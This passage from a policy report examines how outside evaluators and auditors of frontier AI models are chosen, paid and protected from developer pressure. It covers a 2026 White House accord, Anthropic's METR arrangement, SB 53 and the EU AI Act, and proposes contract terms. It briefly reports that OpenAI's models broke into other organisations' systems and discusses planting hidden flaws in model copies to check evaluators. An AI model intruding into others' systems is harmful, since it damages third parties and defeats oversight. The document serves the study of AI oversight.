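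Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could provide a true value against which to check an inspector's report. The person who hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a government institute could work with a developer to train a copy of a model with a known hidden flaw and send it to evaluators alongside ordinary models. An evaluator that missed the flaw could not blame the scoring rules. However, evaluators might learn to recognise such copies, and finding a planted flaw would not prove that they could find an unexpected one.

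Paying for accuracy would be the riskiest of the four changes to copy. Gujarat could rank dozens of auditors, but if there are only four evaluators, the bottom quarter is a single organisation, which may have been unlucky. If pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, both would have reason to use the same standard tests and would be more likely to miss the same problems. A bonus for each hazard found would encourage exaggeration. It would be fairer to base the bonus on finding flaws planted in copies of the model, as long as some copies had none, so that an evaluator could lose money for a false alarm as well as for a miss.

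## White House accord auditors and contract terms that protect a safety test

In the United States, six AI companies have promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Unlike the plants in Gujarat's experiment, they can apparently choose and pay the auditors themselves. The accord is so far too vague for investors or customers to use as a ready-made safety condition, so those who want a reliable test will have to write most of the terms themselves.

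### What the companies promised

President Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It has four layers, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

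The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

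The auditors will be hired a month before the standards they will apply are due. Because the standards are internal, each company may write the rules that its own auditor applies. An auditor hired early could push for stricter rules, but it would then be assessing its own advice, which certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to do.

It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. Under the September text, they assess whether a company's controls work, much as an accountant does for a SOC 2 report. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. Few organisations are good at both. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance firms know how to check controls and evidence,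 but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai also points out that the accord does not specify who can be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. These gaps are real, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from formal qualifications for auditors.

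The December commitments, as The Jerusalem Post reports them, do not cover payment, access or publication either. Without further terms, the developer will presumably pay its auditor, decide which models, records and employees the auditor may see, and control what becomes public. It could also replace an auditor whose first report it disliked.

After a bad finding, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, though the published commitments do not require the company to delay a release or to tell its investors, its customers or the government. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release under the company's terms with the attorneys general, but the accord does not appear to give the other companies' committees a similar power.

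A committee with that power could matter a great deal. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If that report is right, OpenAI employees saw the danger but could not make the company act.

The accord also has no stated penalty for missing a date. The government has some informal leverage, because its task force began a 120-day review in mid-October to settle how the government should handle AI. That review should end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the January deadline, and the accord mentions possible future laws. A company that openly ignored its promises would give officials a reason to propose some. However, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that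 the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The task force's leaders have also warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" will not be tolerated. One of them, Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to report hacks, breaches and similar incidents. This could reveal actual failures sooner, but an auditor's finding that a model is dangerous might not count as an incident until something goes wrong.

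The published commitments also set no date by which an auditor must finish, as Stan notes. Auditors therefore avoid the kind of deadline that seems to have harmed some FDA reviews. But a company can meet the 31 December date just by signing a contract with an auditor, so an investor who agreed to pay on "compliance with the White House accord" might owe the money before anyone had tested anything.

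The accord places no duties on investors. Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested tens of billions of dollars in the companies being audited, did not sign it. Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it signed as a developer.

OpenAI did link its own fundraising to safety that day, when Sam Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is a sort of safety milestone, but OpenAI decides when it is confident enough. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could afford to wait.

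### Anthropic's outside evaluators

Anthropic has published more than the accord requires about how it will work with outsiders. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

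Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which accepts no money from AI companies, comes close to meeting this standard. Accenture is harder to judge because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models.

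Anthropic has not said how much of its share will go to Accenture. If Accenture received all of it, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose that, but Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work, is much smaller, and its managers might be much less willing to lose the contract. An investor checking whether an evaluator depended on a developer would therefore have to look at the team doing the work as well as the parent company.

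Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. Anthropic had published its own update a week before her article and does not appear to have replied to her publicly.

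METR's November assessment partly answers her question. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could tell readers whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, but readers can still see roughly where the gaps are.

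### Laws and proposals

State and European laws are more specific than the accord but leave developers with most of the control over their evaluators. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that ran a test three times and published the best result as if it were the only one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $1 billion tranche.

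The European Union's AI Act goes further, imposing duties on companies whose most capable models could pose large-scale risks. A code of practice published in 2025 gives these companies a way to comply. Under the code, independent outsiders should evaluate such a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe enough, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and the code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

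The Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint its own experts to evaluate it. A developer cannot replace those experts with more lenient ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules, or up to $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. A fine that large could outweigh a funding tranche, if the Commission were willing to impose it.

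| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside assessment required? | Promised, but voluntary | No, only disclosure of any outside involvement | Yes for companies that follow the code, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can also appoint experts |
| Penalty for a breach | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking the Act |

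The FRONTIER Act, a bill under discussion in 2026, would place oversight of AI developers outside the companies rather than in an industry-run body. An August article in Fortune (2026) predicted that the bill would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More evaluators would be welcome, but SOC 2 audits already have a large market, and some auditors feel that competition pushes them to cut corners. Whether a market for AI verification improved the tests would depend on who chose the evaluators.

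The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and could probably agree on testing rules faster than Congress could pass a law. But they would also be writing the rules for their own auditors, with no payers or potential victims involved, and they share an interest in keeping audits affordable.

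Evaluators and researchers have written stricter proposals. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as the verification of a developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information. It also proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An audit at any of these levels, or below all of them, could satisfy the accord as it stands. If a contract named a level, the investor would at least know what kind of audit it was relying on.

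### What stricter rules would cost

These protections have drawbacks, partly because there are so few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can rigorously and securely assess the most advanced models, and that a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Because of the accord, six companies are now seeking evaluators at the same time.

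Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of evaluators further. Banning evaluators that do any other business with AI developers would exclude most large consultancies, and banning shareholdings would exclude many of the people who know the models best. A narrower rule might be enough. It could stop evaluators from assessing controls they helped design, and require them to disclose their other ties before work begins, as Desai recommends. Disclosure lets an investor reject an evaluator whose ties look too close, although it does not remove the conflict itself.

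Rotating evaluators prevents them from becoming too friendly with a developer, but also wastes what they have learned. Suppose an evaluator needs eight weeks to understand a developer's systems (an invented figure). That would take up about 15% of a one-year term, but only 5% of a three-year term. The loss from rotation could be smaller than this suggests, because AI companies change their systems so often that much of an outgoing evaluator's knowledge may soon be out of date. A fixed term of about three years, which the developer cannot shorten, seems a reasonable compromise.

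Access and disclosure create security risks. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model has an account or a laptop that somebody could steal. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, examines this problem in a report on secure third-party access. A published report can also help attackers if it explains how to get round a safeguard. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing, and AI evaluators could do the same.

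Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with when the investor is also a competitor. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could speed up other AI developers. Google is both such a developer and an investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let an evaluator send Google an unredacted report. The two companies could instead appoint an outside expert to read the full version and tell Google only whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

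### Terms for a contract

An investor that wants a safety condition can write most of these protections into its own contract without waiting for a law. The following terms are a starting point for a lawyer and are meant for a contract that the investor, the developer and the evaluator all sign.

1. The investor pays within ten business days of receiving the evaluator's final report, whatever the report concludes.
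2. The evaluator runs the attached test plan on the named version of the model. If that plan becomes impossible or out of date, an outside expert named in the contract decides whether a replacement is at least as strict.
3. The evaluator logs every run of the test before it starts, including any run by the developer, and the final report lists them all.
4. The evaluator sends its report to the investor and the developer's board on the same day, and may publish it 90 days later.
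5. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but not unfavourable conclusions. The evaluator may tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether its findings depend on it.
6. If the test runs late, the payment date moves with it, and neither the payment nor the evaluator's fee falls.
7. The developer does not release the model until an independent committee of its board has read the report and approved the release in writing.
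8. The parties publicly announce any change to these terms, and any decision to waive them, within five business days.

The evaluator's fee needs similar protection. American accountants may not charge an audit client a fee that depends on the result, and the same rule makes sense for people who test AI models. The investor could put the whole fee into a separate account when the parties sign, so that neither side can withhold it after a bad report. But the investor may also want the model to pass, so it should not choose the evaluator alone. If the parties cannot agree on an evaluator, a government institute could choose one.

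The second term stops the developer from loosening the test by rewriting its safety framework. It also allows a substitute, an option Auris's former shareholders didn't have when the FDA closed the route named in their contract.

A log of test runs serves the same purpose in an AI contract as a registry does in drug trials. The log should cover only runs of the agreed test plan on the named version, because the developer will find fewer problems if it isn't free to test its model informally while building it. A developer could still practise on an earlier version until it knew what would pass. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret, although the contract would then have to describe the test without revealing them.

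METR has already written a workable model for the fifth term. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement takes one line, does the developer no harm if it is true, and helps an investor judge how far to rely on the public version.

Delaying the payment also costs money, about $3.3 million for a month's delay on $1 billion at 4% interest. The investor could place the money in an account that earns interest for the developer, so that a delay would do little harm to a company with other sources of cash. If the company is about to run out of cash, the investor could release part of the sum early as a loan. The investor should have no control over the evaluator's schedule, because it could otherwise keep the test from finishing to postpone a payment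 it no longer wanted to make.

The eighth term responds to Amazon's investment in OpenAI, where Amazon could pay early and the two companies could change any condition by agreement. A contract cannot easily stop its parties from agreeing to change it, but publicity would at least let other investors, customers and regulators learn that a safety condition had been dropped.

A customer needs different terms from an investor. An investor can reasonably pay for a finished test and then decide what to do next, but a hospital should not have to buy a diagnostic system that has failed one. The hospital could pay a fixed sum towards the evaluation once it is complete, and decide whether to buy the system after its own staff have read the report. The developer would still want a good result because it wants the sale, but with no pass mark in the contract, it would gain less from barely clearing a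 threshold.

### The $1 billion example with payment on completion

In the earlier example, an investor paid a developer $1 billion if a test found no serious hazard. Rushing the test raised the developer's expected payment by $60 million, and halving the chance of a hazard raised it by $80 million. If the investor instead pays when the test is complete, the developer receives $1 billion whatever the test finds. This removes the $60 million gain from rushing, but also the $80 million reward for making the model safer.

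The investor also loses, because its expected payment rises from $840 million to $1 billion, although it could offset this by offering $840 million instead. More seriously, in 16% of cases it would pay for a model in which the evaluator had just found a serious hazard. In return, it would get a report that the developer had less reason to distort, which it could use to decide whether to invest again. The prospect of another investment will also put some pressure on the test, much as rating agencies were reluctant to downgrade companies about to negotiate a new loan.

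The prospect of losing sales still gives the developer some financial reason to make its model safer. Suppose the new model would bring in $2 billion a year, and a serious finding would lead the board committee to delay it for three months, at a cost of $500 million in lost sales. Halving the hazard lowers the chance of a serious finding from 16% to 8%, which saves the developer an expected $40 million. But rushing the test instead lowers the chance from 16% to 10%, which saves an expected $30 million. The power to stop a release therefore brings back some of the temptation to rush the test that payment on completion removes. That power is still worth having, because without it the company could release a model it knew was dangerous.

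An investor could add a reward by making a small part of the payment depend on the result. If it paid $900 million on completion and $100 million for a pass, the developer would gain $8 million from halving the hazard and $6 million from rushing. The ratio between these gains is the same as when the whole $1 billion depended on a pass, but the developer now has much more to lose if somebody catches it rushing.

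Let C be the payment for completion and B the bonus for a pass, both in millions of dollars, and suppose the developer loses all of it if the investor discovers that the test was rushed. Ignoring sales, rushing does not pay if the chance of discovery, q, satisfies

q > 0.06B / (C + 0.9B).

q has to be at least 6.7% (about 1 in 15) when the whole $1 billion depends on a pass, but only 0.6% (about 1 in 165) with the split payment. The investor then needs less than a tenth of the checking while keeping a tenth of the original reward for safety.

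The investor could also hold back part of the money until people have used the model for a while. For example, it could pay $900 million on completion and the remaining $100 million two years later, unless a serious hazard has by then come to light in a model that the developer released. If half of released hazards come to light in that time, rushing the test would cost the developer $3 million, because a rushed test lets more hazards through. Halving the hazard would earn it $1 million. These incentives are small, but both favor safety, which is not true of the incentives created by a bonus for passing.

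The table combines the investor's payment with the effect on sales. It leaves out any revenue the developer gains from finishing the test sooner.

| How the investor pays $1 billion | Developer's gain from rushing | Developer's gain from halving the hazard | Chance of discovery needed to make rushing unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it for a pass | $90 million | $120 million | 10% |
| All of it on completion | $30 million | $40 million | 3.0% |
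| $900 million on completion, $100 million for a pass | $36 million | $48 million | 3.6% |
| $900 million on completion, $100 million after two years without a serious hazard | $27 million | $41 million | 2.7% |

On these invented figures, the delayed payment does slightly better than payment on completion alone, and both need far less checking than a contract that pays only for a pass. Of the last three options, the small bonus for passing rewards safety most, so an investor confident of catching a rushed test might prefer it. An investor that expected to see little of the testing would do better without the bonus.

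All of this depends on the threat to take the money back, which may be hard to carry out. A developer will probably have spent the first $900 million before anyone discovers a rushed test, and a court may take years to decide whether the test was inadequate. The log of test runs and an unannounced repeat of part of the test would help. The investor could also keep a larger share in a separate account until the repeat was finished.

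Holding back $500 million instead of $100 million would make the effects of the delayed payment five times as large, so rushing would cost the developer $15 million and halving the hazard would earn it $5 million. But a young company may need that money to build its next model, and Laux's work on venture finance suggests that founders who are short of cash are least able to afford contracts that discourage manipulation. A delayed payment would also give the developer a reason to hide hazards after release, so an outside expert would have to decide whether any had been discovered. For the rarest and most serious dangers, two years without a discovery would be weak evidence that the model was safe, and the developer would probably collect the money even if it wasn't.
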